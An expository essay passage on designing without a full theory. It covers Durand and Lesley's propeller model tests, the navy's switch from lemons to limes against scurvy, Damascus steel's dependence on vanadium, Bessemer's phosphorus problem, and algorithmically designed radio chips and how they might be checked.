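| Pitch along the blade | Uniform, varying | Uniform | A few, all slight |
| Average blade width | 15% or 20% of the radius | Narrow | Some wide blades with a curved face were slightly better in the same slow conditions |
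| Outline | Nearly straight, tapering | Tapering | A few, in maximum efficiency only |
| Driving face of the blade | Flat, curved | Flat | None |

Durand and Lesley varied the shape of the propeller blades and ran each model under many conditions of use, changing the speed of the air and the speed of rotation. *The Durand Lesley Propeller Collection* (2015) notes that engineers used this method widely, but historians paid it little attention until Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, made it a case study in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*.

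Durand combined those two speeds with the diameter in a single number, *V/ND*. Here *V* is the airspeed, *N* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter, so *V/ND* is how many diameters the airplane moves forward in each turn. If two propellers have the same shape and the same *V/ND*, their blades meet the air at the same angles, whatever their size. Their pull, or thrust, *T*, then depends on the density of the air, ρ, in a simple way:

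*T* = *C* × ρ × *V*² × *D*²

Durand measured *C* for each model and plotted it against *V/ND*. In his worked example, a designer wants an 8-foot propeller of the same shape as the first model, turning 1,200 times a minute at 72 miles per hour and an altitude of 3,000 feet. The airspeed is 105.6 feet per second and the propeller turns 20 times a second, so *V/ND* is 105.6 / (20 × 8), or 0.66. The chart gives *C* as 0.00685 at that point, and the air weighs 0.071 pounds per cubic foot:

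*T* = 0.00685 × 0.071 × 105.6² × 8² ≈ 347 pounds

From a second curve the designer finds that the engine must supply 89.5 horsepower and that the propeller will be 74 percent efficient. The same formula gives a pull of about 8.5 pounds for the 3-foot model in a 30-mile-per-hour wind. The designer can predict a force 41 times as large as the model's without knowing how the air flows around the blade.

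The formula is only approximate. Durand listed about fifteen quantities that might affect a propeller, including the air's viscosity (its internal friction) and its compressibility. A 3-foot model of an 8-foot propeller would need a wind 2.7 times as fast as the airplane to reproduce the effects of viscosity, but a wind exactly as fast as the airplane to reproduce those of compressibility. Only a full-size model could meet both conditions, so Durand ignored both effects. He acknowledged that he could not justify this by reasoning alone and that the evidence had to come from experience.

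Some of that evidence came from four propellers of the same shape, 30 to 48 inches across, which gave nearly the same values of *C*. In 1924, Lesley ran a harder test, using five propellers about 8 feet across on an airplane. To measure the airplane's drag, the crew first glided with the propeller turning just fast enough to have no effect. They then worked out the thrust in powered flight from that drag and the angle of climb or descent. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, found that efficiency was close to the predictions from the models, but thrust and the power used were both 6 to 10 percent higher than predicted.

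They estimated power from ground tests of the engine, which seems to have lost about 3.5 percent of its power during the flights, so the power figures are somewhat uncertain. But they found thrust separately, and it also differed from the prediction by a similar amount, so the difference was probably real. It was small enough for a designer to allow for it.

The charts remained useful even though theory was improving. Engineers had to make four sets of corrections to calculate a propeller's performance from tests of wing sections, and *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* calls the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory". The test results also helped people look for simpler rules. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* finds that, under flight conditions, a graph of the speed of the air behind a propeller against the speed of its blade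 tips is a straight line. The line depends mainly on the effective width and pitch of the blades, so designers could estimate the performance of similar, untested propellers.

### Steps and safety margins

The bridge and propeller engineers followed roughly the same method:

1. Choose the variables that define the design and the conditions in which people will use it.
2. Change one or several of them and hold the rest fixed.
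3. Measure how each version performs, and load some versions until they fail if failure is the main concern.
4. Chart the results to find the operating range, and check some of them at full size.
5. Keep the actual design inside that range by a safety margin.

A safety margin allows for differences between the tests and real use. Suppose an engineer calculates from model tests that a girder will break at 100 tons. The full-size girder might be 10 percent weaker than the scaling rule predicts, poor workmanship might reduce its strength by another 15 percent, and the loads might be 20 percent heavier than planned. The engineer should then plan for no more than 100 × 0.90 × 0.85 / 1.20, or about 64 tons. A proof test of the finished girder could reveal some of the poor workmanship and allow a smaller margin.

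But a margin against one kind of failure may not protect against another. A sandstone pier could be about 40 times as tall as the vault at Beauvais before its own weight crushed it. Even if the vault and roof used up most of that margin, the stone was in little danger of being crushed, and the choir still fell. Fairbairn's model showed a good margin against a steady load, but trains load and unload a bridge thousands of times. In 1864, fourteen years after the bridge opened, Fairbairn wrote in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact* that the question of how vibration and repeated strain affect iron had been "left in abeyance for a number of years".

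### Where the method fails

The number of tests grows very quickly with the number of variables. Durand needed 48 models for five features. Trying just two values of each of his fifteen quantities in every combination would have taken 32,768 tests, and trying three values of each would have taken more than 14 million. He could leave out most of the quantities because he knew enough physics to expect their effects to be small. Someone who does not understand the device has less basis for choosing what to leave out, and many machine-made designs have far more than fifteen variables.

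Engineers can save work by changing one variable at a time, as Smeaton did with the steam engine, but they may miss interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose a propeller is 70 percent efficient. Widening its blades alone lowers this to 68 percent, and curving their faces alone lowers it to 67, but doing both raises it to 75. An engineer who tried each change separately would reject both and miss the better design. Durand could detect interactions among his five features because he had tested every combination. For example, curving the driving face raised the power a propeller used by 11 to 35 percent, and the increase was greater for narrow blades than for wide ones.

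He and Lesley found another interaction when they put a model airplane behind the propeller. The model lowered efficiency by about 3 to 5 percent. The loss seemed greater for high pitch and narrow blades, the features that had done best when they tested the propellers alone. They warned that they had tried too few shapes to draw a general conclusion.

Vincenti found an interaction in his own research on supersonic wings in the 1940s. A new theory, which ignored friction, predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were farther forward. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how his team tested two such wings, one thickest at 20 percent of the distance from front to back and the other at 50 percent. The first had more drag. Turbulent air causes more friction, so the team looked for turbulence by coating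 the wings with a liquid that dries faster where the flow is turbulent. The flow was smooth over about three-quarters of the second wing but only a quarter of the first. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced one kind of drag, as the theory predicted, but increased the drag from friction.

Other effects appear only at full size or full speed. At 1,800 turns a minute, the tips of an 8-foot propeller move at about 750 feet per second, two-thirds of the speed of sound. As airplanes got faster, engineers could no longer ignore the compressibility of the air. Stack, Draley and colleagues measured its effects on two propellers in a high-speed tunnel, at airspeeds of up to 0.725 times the speed of sound. A designer could not have predicted these effects from Durand's charts. If the airspeed and the turns per minute both double, *V/ND* stays the same, so the propeller is at the same point on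 the chart even if its tips move faster than sound.

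## When conditions change: scurvy, Damascus steel and Bessemer steel

Propeller designers could at least expect trouble at high speeds, because they knew that air is compressible. People without a theory often don't know which conditions their technique depends on, and may change one without noticing. The British navy lost an effective protection against scurvy this way, and Asian swordsmiths may have lost the pattern on Damascus blades for a similar reason. In 1856, ironmasters who had bought Henry Bessemer's new steel process found that it made brittle metal from their iron.

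### Lind's twelve patients

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell and rot, spots appear on the legs, and the patient grows weak and eventually dies. Lloyd reports in *The Conquest of Scurvy* that 1,051 of the 1,955 men on Commodore Anson's voyage round the world in the 1740s died, nearly all from scurvy.

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were "as similar as I could have them". They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same basic diet. He gave each of six treatments to two men:

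| Daily treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon, for six days | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | Some improvement |
| Elixir of vitriol (diluted sulphuric acid with spices), also as a gargle | Cleaner mouths, no other benefit |
| Vinegar, also as a gargle | No marked change |
| Half a pint of seawater | No marked change |
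| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients | No marked change |

Lloyd dates the trial to 1746 and writes that most of the other men died, but Lind dates it to 1747 and mentions no deaths.

Lind gave each treatment to only two men, but the men who ate fruit recovered so much faster than the others that chance is an unlikely explanation. He had no theory to guide his choice of treatments. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, points out that the trial succeeded because just one of the six treatments contained a useful amount of vitamin C. If Lind had chosen six remedies from the preacher John Wesley's popular medical handbook, such as nettle juice and watercress, all twelve men would probably have recovered, and he would have learned little about which remedy was best.

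Fresh fruit did not keep on long voyages, so Lind recommended heating the juice for several hours until it became a syrup. He wrote that the syrup would stay good for years, but he cited no trial to support this. Hughes made the syrup by Lind's recipe and found that the heating destroyed half the vitamin C. After four weeks in storage, 87 percent of the original amount was gone. By Hughes's measurements, the fresh juice of one small orange held about 15 milligrams, and month-old syrup made from the same amount of juice held about 2 milligrams. A daily intake of 5 to 10 milligrams seems to be enough to prevent scurvy.

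Captain Cook tried the syrup and thought little of it. He preferred malt, which contains almost no vitamin C, but he also collected fresh vegetables wherever he landed, and these probably kept his crews healthy. The navy followed his advice and issued malt.

### The lemon ration

The navy adopted lemon juice in 1795, after a voyage to Madras on which the crew drank it daily and nobody developed scurvy. The voyage lasted 23 weeks according to Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin*, and 19 according to the James Lind Library. The standard ration became an ounce of juice a day, with sugar, starting after two weeks at sea.

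Chick reports that Haslar, the naval hospital near Portsmouth, admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two between 1806 and 1810. Lloyd states that the Channel Fleet landed 2,400 cases at Haslar after a single cruise in 1780. The James Lind Library cites figures published in 1815 that put the two late cases in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars. The numbers and dates differ, but all three sources show that scurvy almost disappeared. Britain was at war in both periods, so a return to peacetime sailing can't explain the fall.

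Lemon juice may not account for all of the decline in scurvy. Harrison notes in *Scurvy on sea and land* that the navy introduced it at the same time as better provisions and other important health reforms. Nobody knew how much each change had contributed, or what in the juice prevented scurvy.

### From lemons to limes

In about 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies. Lloyd suggests that it did so because limes were cheaper and the Latin names of the two fruits made them seem nearly the same. According to the blog Idle Words, the government also preferred to buy from British plantations, and many people believed that lemons worked because they were acidic, so they expected the more acidic lime to work even better. Neither Lloyd nor Chick mentions acidity as a reason for the switch, so this belief may have played only a small part.

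Lind's trial had already given good reason to doubt the acid theory. Four of his twelve patients took vinegar or sulphuric acid, and their scurvy did not improve. *Excerpt from James Lind* (2023), the American Revolution Institute's reprint of part of his treatise, also describes a marine named Walsh who took elixir of vitriol for three weeks and developed scurvy anyway.

Later tests found that fresh lime juice is about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. By the figures in Lloyd's table of foods, an ounce of fresh lemon juice contains roughly 13 milligrams of vitamin C, a little more than a sailor needs. An ounce of fresh lime juice would therefore provide the equivalent of about 3 milligrams, which is too little. The navy's lime juice was weaker still, because it stood in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and both air and copper help destroy the vitamin.

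The switch caused no obvious outbreak in the navy for about fifteen years. A person may live on a bad diet for four to eight months before showing clear symptoms of scurvy. Steamships had shortened most voyages to less than that, and sailors were eating better food on land. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) finds that these improvements made it harder to tell whether the juice worked. A crew that came home healthy after two months at sea would have been just as healthy without it.

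### The Arctic expedition of 1875

In 1875 George Nares took the ships *Alert* and *Discovery* towards the North Pole. The crews spent the winter on board with a daily ration of lime juice, and in April 1876 sledge parties set out across the ice. Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee* records that scurvy appeared in the northern party after about 10 days, in the eastern party after 17 and in the western party after 27. Of the expedition's 60 cases, 58 were among the sledge crews.

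Nares had not supplied the sledges with lime juice, because it froze solid and the men would have needed extra fuel to melt it. An Admiralty committee blamed the outbreak on this decision. That does not fit the timing, because men who had been properly protected all winter could hardly have developed scurvy within ten days of stopping the juice. Nares had even doubled their ration for a time before they left. At first he thought they had set out with the disease already in them. He was probably right, but he later accepted that sledge crews needed the juice.

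The parties did have some lime juice. Captain Markham took several bottles and gave juice to his sick men, and one member of Parliament said that this eased their suffering. According to Freeze Frame, an archive of polar photographs, diaries from the expedition also mention lime juice on the sledges.

The committee could blame the outbreak on broken rules, so it had little reason to suspect the juice. The same can happen with any technique that people must apply correctly, because after a failure someone can usually find a rule that its users broke.

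An earlier expedition had done much better. The *Investigator* left for the Arctic in 1850 carrying lemon juice, and scurvy did not appear for more than two years. An 1859 review, *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, credited measures such as dry decks, flannel next to the skin and daily sea-bathing.

Lemon juice had sometimes failed too. *The health of nine Royal Naval Arctic crews, 1848 to 1854* (Millar, Bowman and colleagues, 2016) reports 68 recorded cases of scurvy, four of them fatal, in the surgeons' books of six ships that used it. The navy often boiled the juice or added brandy, and both practices probably destroyed some of the vitamin. One squadron received boiled juice that was more than two years old. On the *Investigator*, scurvy appeared only after the captain had cut the ration of preserved potatoes, so the potatoes had probably been helping to prevent it. The lemon ration therefore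 seems to have given little more protection than the crews needed even before 1860, and the switch to limes seems to have removed that small surplus.

### Tainted meat and guinea pigs

After the Nares expedition, doctors began to look for other causes of scurvy. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in 1894–1897, one party ate fresh bear meat without lime juice and stayed healthy. The ship's crew ate canned and salted meat and took lime juice every day under a doctor's supervision, but they developed scurvy and two died. Some doctors concluded that slightly spoiled meat was poisoning the sailors.

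Comparing the two groups' health gave good evidence that the lime juice didn't work, but it couldn't show whether the preserved meat contained a poison or the fresh meat contained something the body needs. Researchers had recently found that bacteria caused several other diseases, which made the idea of a poison more attractive.

Robert Falcon Scott planned the food for his Antarctic expedition of 1901–1904 around this theory. The organisers left out salt meat, and medical staff inspected every tin as it was opened. Scurvy broke out anyway. The men recovered after Scott gave them fresh seal meat and the doctor grew watercress. Since both foods contain vitamin C and neither was spoiled, the recovery fitted either theory. For the next sledge journey, Scott had seal meat boiled repeatedly to reduce its weight, which removed the vitamin, and all three men developed scurvy.

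Researchers made better progress with animals. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich in Norway reported that guinea pigs on a diet of grain alone developed a fatal disease much like scurvy, and that cabbage or fruit juice prevented it. They were lucky to choose guinea pigs, which, like people, have to get vitamin C from food. Most animals make their own.

During the First World War, army doctors reported that lime juice was not protecting troops in the Middle East, and Chick and others at London's Lister Institute tested the juice. They fed guinea pigs and monkeys a diet without vitamin C, added measured amounts of different foods, and looked for the smallest dose that prevented scurvy. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that preserved lime juice was useless. One monkey developed severe scurvy on 5 cubic centimetres of fresh lime juice a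 day, then recovered on the same amount of lemon juice. Meanwhile, A. H. Smith searched the Admiralty's records and found that the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice and that Nares's ships had carried lime juice.

Chemists did not isolate vitamin C until about 1932. The animal tests therefore measured a substance nobody could yet identify, much as assayers had measured gold before they understood what happened in the furnace.

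### A pattern that depended on the ore

The finest Damascus swords have a pattern of pale, wavy lines on a nearly black surface. Smiths forged them from small ingots of Indian steel, known as wootz, that contained about 1.5 percent carbon. The best blades date from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Smiths seem to have stopped making high-quality patterns around 1750 and poor ones by the early nineteenth century.

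A microscope shows that the pale lines are bands of tiny particles of cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon. The metallurgist John Verhoeven and the knifemaker Alfred Pendray spent years trying to reproduce them. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, which they wrote with Dauksch, reports that they can now do so reliably, but only if the steel contains traces of certain elements. Vanadium is among the most effective, and 40 parts per million is enough. They discovered its effect partly by accident, because one of their raw materials came from a Canadian ore that contains vanadium.

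Verhoeven and colleagues trace the pattern to vanadium, which collects in the parts of an ingot that solidify last. Forging flattens these parts into thin layers. The smith repeatedly heats the steel to just below the temperature at which all the cementite would dissolve. Each heating dissolves small cementite particles but leaves larger ones, and the vanadium seems to help the particles in its layers stay large. The bands become clear after six to eight rounds of heating. Verhoeven and colleagues could destroy the bands by overheating the steel and restore them by repeating the cycle, but they had not yet settled how vanadium helps some particles stay larger than others.

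The researchers also analysed seven old blades. Six contained between 40 and 270 parts per million of vanadium. The seventh had less than 10, but it had 500 parts per million of manganese, and 200 is enough to produce bands. These results fit the theory, but all seven blades had patterns, so they don't show whether old blades without a pattern contained less of these elements. The forging experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers could control what went into the steel.

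An ingot with enough vanadium looks the same as one without it, and the pattern becomes visible only near the end of the work, after the smith has ground away the blade's outer layer. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore suggest that several generations of smiths received ingots from one suitable source of ore, which then ran out or became inaccessible. The smiths followed their old methods, but the pattern no longer appeared, so they stopped teaching those methods to apprentices. Even if suitable ore turned up later, nobody would have known how to use it.

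Other explanations are that wars and new rulers disrupted the trade in ingots, that guns reduced the demand for fine swords, and that British rule and cheap European steel ruined Indian steelmakers. Craftsmen also made this kind of steel outside India, for example at Merv in Central Asia in the ninth century. If swordsmiths were still getting ingots from several regions in 1750, the loss of one Indian ore could not have ended the craft everywhere.

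These causes could have acted together. A change of ore would have led smiths to make swords with worse patterns, while a loss of interest among customers would have meant fewer swords, though not necessarily worse ones. The poorer patterns after 1750 fit a change of ore slightly better, but smiths with fewer orders might also have lost some of their skill. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that measuring these elements in the Indian ores that steelmakers used would test their theory.

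### Bessemer's iron

In August 1856 Bessemer announced that he could make steel by blowing air through molten pig iron, the carbon-rich metal from a blast furnace. Oxygen in the air burned off the carbon, and the burning kept the metal hot, so the process needed no extra fuel. Four ironmasters paid a total of £27,000 for licences, but the metal they made was brittle and almost useless.

Bessemer had happened to use pig iron from Blaenavon in Wales, which contained little phosphorus. Most British ores contained more, and about 0.1 percent can be enough to make steel brittle when it is cold. Ironmasters had been able to use these ores for decades because the older refining method, in which a worker stirred the iron in a furnace, removed much of the phosphorus. Bessemer's process left it in the metal. The blast also left too much oxygen in the steel, which Robert Mushet corrected by adding iron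 rich in manganese.

Unlike the navy, the licensees noticed their problem at once, because the metal broke when they worked it. Chemists could measure phosphorus, so Bessemer could find the cause without waiting for a new theory. He bought back the licences, switched to low-phosphorus iron and opened his own steelworks in Sheffield. For the next twenty years, steelmakers kept to conditions where the process worked by choosing ores low in phosphorus.

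In the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a clerk in a London police court, and his cousin Percy Gilchrist, a chemist, found a way to use the other ores. The blast turned phosphorus into an oxide, but the usual converter (the vessel that held the molten iron) had a lining rich in silica. In those conditions the phosphorus went back into the metal. Thomas and Gilchrist used a lining of burnt dolomite, a rock similar to limestone, and added lime, which combined with the oxide:

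P₂O₅ + 3CaO → Ca₃(PO₄)₂

The calcium phosphate floated off in the slag, the layer of waste on top of the metal. Bessemer had avoided most ores because of this problem, but Thomas and Gilchrist understood the chemistry well enough to make them usable.

### Guarding against an unknown condition

Keeping records of materials and suppliers is probably the easiest precaution. Smith could compare the two Arctic expeditions decades later because the Admiralty had kept records of its juice. But the records need to be detailed enough to show when a material changes. Sailors called both juices "lime juice", and a bladesmith who noted only that his ingots came from India would not have known when the mine changed.

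People can't record a condition they don't know about, but they can keep samples. A swordsmith who had stored a few old ingots could have forged one alongside a new one. If only the old ingot developed the pattern, he would have known that the steel had changed, even if he had never heard of vanadium. A copy that seems identical also needs testing, as engineers learned from an evolved circuit that worked on only one chip.

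A retest after a substitution has to be at least as demanding as the hardest expected use. The navy could have tried limes on a hundred two-month voyages without seeing any scurvy, but crews given water instead would have avoided it too. A better trial would have put lemons on some ships and limes on others for at least eight months, with no fresh food.

Running the old version of a technique beside the new one is a good way to compare them, but only if the old version still works. On Arctic voyages that began in 1850, the navy boiled half of the lemon juice and added brandy to the other half to find out which method was better. The *Investigator*'s surgeon concluded that both kinds worked. But the men were also eating preserved potatoes, and there was no group without juice, so they might have stayed healthy for as long even if neither kind had worked.

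People find it hardest to keep checking a technique after the problem it was meant to solve has stopped. In 1900 a medical editorial, *The Lime-Juice Ration*, called scurvy "practically a disease of the past" and said doctors had long taken it on faith that juice had nearly ended it. By then the navy had been using limes for about forty years. After Holst and Frølich published their results in 1907, the navy could have fed samples from each delivery to guinea pigs and found out within weeks that the juice did not work.

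## Chips, antennas and medicines designed by machine

The navy did not know what in lemon juice prevented scurvy, so it could not predict that limes would work less well. Engineers who have a computer design their radio chips often can't say why a layout has the shape it has. But they are better off than the navy was, because they know the physics of the chip and can calculate how the layout will perform before anyone makes it.

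Most of these chips come from *inverse design*, in which an engineer specifies what the circuit must do and a program searches for a layout that does it. Engineers normally start with a familiar circuit and adjust it until it does the job. In *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, Gruet (2026) describes the work of Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and his professor, Hossein Hashemi. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips by hand for nearly thirty years, compares their chips to QR codes and says he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his.

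### How the search works

Much of a radio chip consists of passive parts, metal patterns that carry, split, combine or filter the signals going to and from the transistors. Chenna and Hashemi, in *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, divide the space for such a part into a grid of small squares, or pixels, on several layers. To design a part that combines two signals into one, they followed roughly these steps:

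1. Give each layout a score. Here the score was the weakest transmission at any frequency between 20 and 120 gigahertz.
2. Start with a simple piece of metal that connects all the terminals.
3. Make six altered copies, each with up to nine pixels changed at random.
4. Simulate how radio signals pass through each copy.
5. Keep the best copy if it beats the current layout, and otherwise discard all six.
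6. Repeat until the layout is good enough or time runs out.

The last stage of inverse design is to manufacture the part and measure it.

The number of possible layouts is enormous. With three layers of metal and two layers of vertical connections between them, each position in the grid can take 13 forms, because a connection needs metal both above and below it. The combiner had 88 free positions, which gives 13⁸⁸, or about 10⁹⁸ layouts, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The same researchers' filters had 289 positions, which gives about 10³²². Chenna puts the number for a single component in one of his designs at 10³²⁴.

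The program simulated only 250 to 500 layouts for each combiner, in 6 to 10 hours. Chenna and Hashemi point out that no known method can guarantee the best layout without trying all of them. Gruet writes that the algorithm runs until it finds the best possible design, but Chenna and Hashemi do not claim this in their paper.

In simulation, the combiners lost less signal, covered a wider band and took up less space than earlier ones. Tower Semiconductor manufactured the filters using its standard process, and their measured performance closely followed the simulations. The filters did not outperform the best conventional ones, though Chenna and Hashemi had not tried to maximize their performance. Gruet also reports a power amplifier with an efficiency of more than 30 percent, and an amplifier for weak signals that outperforms previous conventional designs.

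### Learned models and plain search

Chenna's program uses no machine learning and runs a full physics simulation for every layout it tries, which takes several minutes for each batch. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University had earlier found a faster way to search layouts with a single layer of metal. In *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* (2024), Karahan, Liu and Sengupta simulated several hundred thousand random layouts and trained a neural network to predict the results. They combined the network with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and makes new ones by mixing the better ones and adding random changes. The combined program could try about 400,000 layouts in five minutes, with 4,096 in each of 100 generations.

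A learned model can be wrong about a layout, and a search for the highest predicted score tends to pick layouts whose predicted scores are too high. The Princeton group therefore checked its finished designs in a full simulator. It also built an amplifier, whose measured performance agreed well with the simulation. The Engineer quotes Sengupta as saying of such designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He added that some of the AI's arrangements are faulty and human designers still have to correct them.

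Other groups have used learned models in similar ways. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design* (2026), Zhou, Bannister and colleagues designed a filter that passes signals below 7 gigahertz. *End to end RFIC topology synthesis and design* (2025), also from Princeton, describes a method in which the computer chooses the circuit as well as the metal shapes.

| Work | How the program finds designs | How it scores the metal shapes | What the researchers built and measured |
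|---|---|---|---|
| Chenna and Hashemi | Random changes, keeping improvements | Physics simulation | Filters |
| Karahan and colleagues | Genetic algorithm | Learned model | Amplifier |
| Zhou and colleagues | Genetic algorithm | Learned model | Filter |
| *End to end RFIC topology synthesis and design* | Reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) for the circuit | Learned model | Radio chips |

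Learned models are less practical for Chenna's designs because a multilayer layout takes 10 to 20 times as long to simulate as a single-layer one. He estimates that generating the training data would take several decades.

### What is missing

"We do not have any explanation for why these geometries work," Chenna says. He does have a theory, the physics of electricity and magnetism, and a simulator that uses it to calculate how signals pass through a layout, but he lacks the rationale for this arrangement of metal.

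An eighteenth-century physician had no correct theory of smallpox, so he could find out what a different dose would do only by giving it to someone. Chenna, by contrast, can simulate a change to his chip in minutes, and a bad result wastes only some computing time.

Some pixels may have no rationale. Chenna and Hashemi ran the same search twice from the same starting layout and got two filters that looked different but performed almost identically when measured. The program changes several pixels at once and keeps all the changes if the score improves, so useless changes can survive along with useful ones, much as useless steps can survive in a recipe that people copy whole. It still makes sense to ask which pixels matter and what they do.

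Researchers have begun to answer that question for simpler layouts. Zhou and colleagues moved a glass probe over their filter and mapped the electric field above it. At frequencies the filter lets through, the field followed a continuous path of metal from input to output, as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cutoff, it formed standing waves like those in a familiar filter made of parallel lines. This account of how the filter works is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing pixels and predicting the result.

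In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the frequency response of circuits from their layouts. They gave it the layouts as text, with no calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each one as an ordinary circuit. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but the frequencies it predicted for features of the response were about 16 percent too low.

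They then gave the model seven designs that had failed to meet their specifications. It could change up to twelve squares in each design and see the results of five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one design, it identified a large piece of metal connected only to the ground terminal and moved the connection to the signal path by changing two squares. The original design lost 0.80 decibels of signal. The model predicted a loss of 0.42 decibels after the change, and the simulation gave 0.46.

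An explanation that predicts the effect of a change this well is useful even if it is incomplete. But Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the model's repairs with random changes given the same amount of testing. Chenna's program improves designs by making random changes, so some of the seven designs might have improved without any explanation.

### An antenna that flew and a circuit tied to one chip

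Engineers were using such designs long before the present wave of AI. In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas that a genetic algorithm had designed. The antenna was a few bent wires that looked like a badly unfolded paper clip. The program simulated each candidate, and engineers built and measured the best ones. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the first design no longer met the requirements, so the team changed the specification, ran the search again and had a new prototype in about a month. The antenna then went through the usual qualification tests for space hardware. NASA could find out whether the antenna would survive a launch and send a strong enough signal without knowing why the wires bent as they did.

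Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex got a more worrying result in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, and used a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. His program loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip and measured how well it worked, rather than simulating it. After a few thousand generations, the program produced a circuit that could distinguish the tones using at most 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the regular signal that usually synchronizes such circuits.

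Thompson found that some cells had no visible connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well if he held them at a fixed value. The circuit was reliable only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, and it did worse when he loaded it onto another part of the same chip. The search had produced a circuit that relied on physical details that vary within and between chips, which a designer would normally avoid doing.

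The results differed partly because the two programs scored their candidates differently. NASA's program used a simulator that did not model the quirks of individual pieces of wire, so its antenna could not depend on them. Thompson's program measured a real chip, so its scores reflected every physical effect, but only as it occurred in that chip at that temperature. Designers who score real devices therefore need to use several of them under varied conditions. Thompson later did this with a set of chips at different temperatures and got a circuit that worked across them. Designers who use a simulator still need to measure the real device, because the simulator may leave out effects that matter.

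Some designers now include such variation in the search. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition* describes optical parts about 500 times smaller than conventional ones. The program had to find shapes that would still work after small manufacturing errors. When the researchers built and tested the parts, the best mirrors reflected 98.5 percent of the light. *Fully Automatically Synthesized mm-Wave Low-Noise Amplifiers for 5G/6G Applications* (2025) also accounts for variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature. These methods protect only against variations that someone thought to include, so a condition like the vanadium in a swordsmith's ingots could still go unnoticed.

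### One filter, as an overseer would check it

An engineer deciding whether to put one of Chenna's filters in a 5G receiver can't follow the rationale for its design, but the filter is unusually easy to test because it is made only of metal. At normal signal strengths, its response to a mixture of frequencies is the sum of its responses to each one. If she measures it closely enough across the whole band, she knows how it will treat any ordinary signal at that temperature. No gunmaker could test a barrel this completely, and most programmers can't test a program this completely either. An amplifier is harder to test because its transistors respond differently to strong and weak signals.

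She could begin with systematic variation, as Durand did with propellers. Each of the filter's 289 positions can take 12 other forms, so 3,468 layouts differ from it in only one position. Chenna and Hashemi simulated 14 filter layouts in about four minutes. At that rate, she could test all 3,468 in about 17 hours and learn which positions matter most. She would learn little about how positions interact, because there are about six million ways to change two at once, and simulating them all would take more than three years.

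Small variations in manufacturing probably matter more. Chenna and Hashemi argue that errors in the outline of the metal should do little harm, because the pixels are several thousandths of a millimetre wide and such errors are usually a hundred times smaller. The layers can also come out too thick or too thin. If she tried low, normal and high thicknesses for the three metal layers and the two gaps between them, she would need 3⁵ = 243 simulations, which would take a little over an hour. Chenna and Hashemi did not include these variations in their search, but they say that engineers could do so.

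Next she needs measurements of real chips. According to Gruet, Chenna estimates that chip area costs $5,000 to $200,000 per square millimetre. These are presumably prices for small prototype runs, because at those rates a phone chip of 100 square millimetres would cost at least $500,000. One filter covers about 0.03 square millimetres, so its area would cost roughly $150 to $6,000, not counting the contacts needed to measure it.

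By the rule of three, if 300 filters all meet the specification, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of later ones will fail. This holds only if the filters are a fair sample of later production. Three hundred from a single wafer (the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once) are closer to one trial than to 300. Chenna and Hashemi, who have not done a proper statistical study, estimate that one would need thousands of devices.

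| Check | What it can reveal | Approximate cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change each position in simulation | Which parts of the layout matter | 17 hours of computing | Most interactions |
| Vary the layers in simulation | Sensitivity to the factory's process | About an hour of computing | Effects the simulator leaves out |
| Measure sample chips | Errors in the simulation, differences between chips | $150–$6,000 of chip area each, plus the measuring | Ageing, later changes in production |
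| Test every finished filter | Individual defects | Test time for every phone | Defects that appear later |
| Repeat the checks at a new factory | Dependence on the old process | A new prototype run, perhaps a new search | Later changes at that factory |

Testing every finished filter is like proof-testing a gun barrel, except that an ordinary electrical measurement does not strain the part. The test catches bad copies of a good design. But if the design has a weakness that appears only in a hot phone, every copy will pass at room temperature and fail later, so she should also measure some samples while heating and cooling them.

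The missing rationale would cause Chenna the most trouble if she changed factories. With a conventional filter, an engineer knows which piece of metal sets the frequency and can lengthen or shorten it to suit the new process. Chenna would have to run the search again. The first filters took about 43 hours of computing each, which costs little compared with a skilled engineer's time, but a new search might produce a different layout that needs all the same checks.

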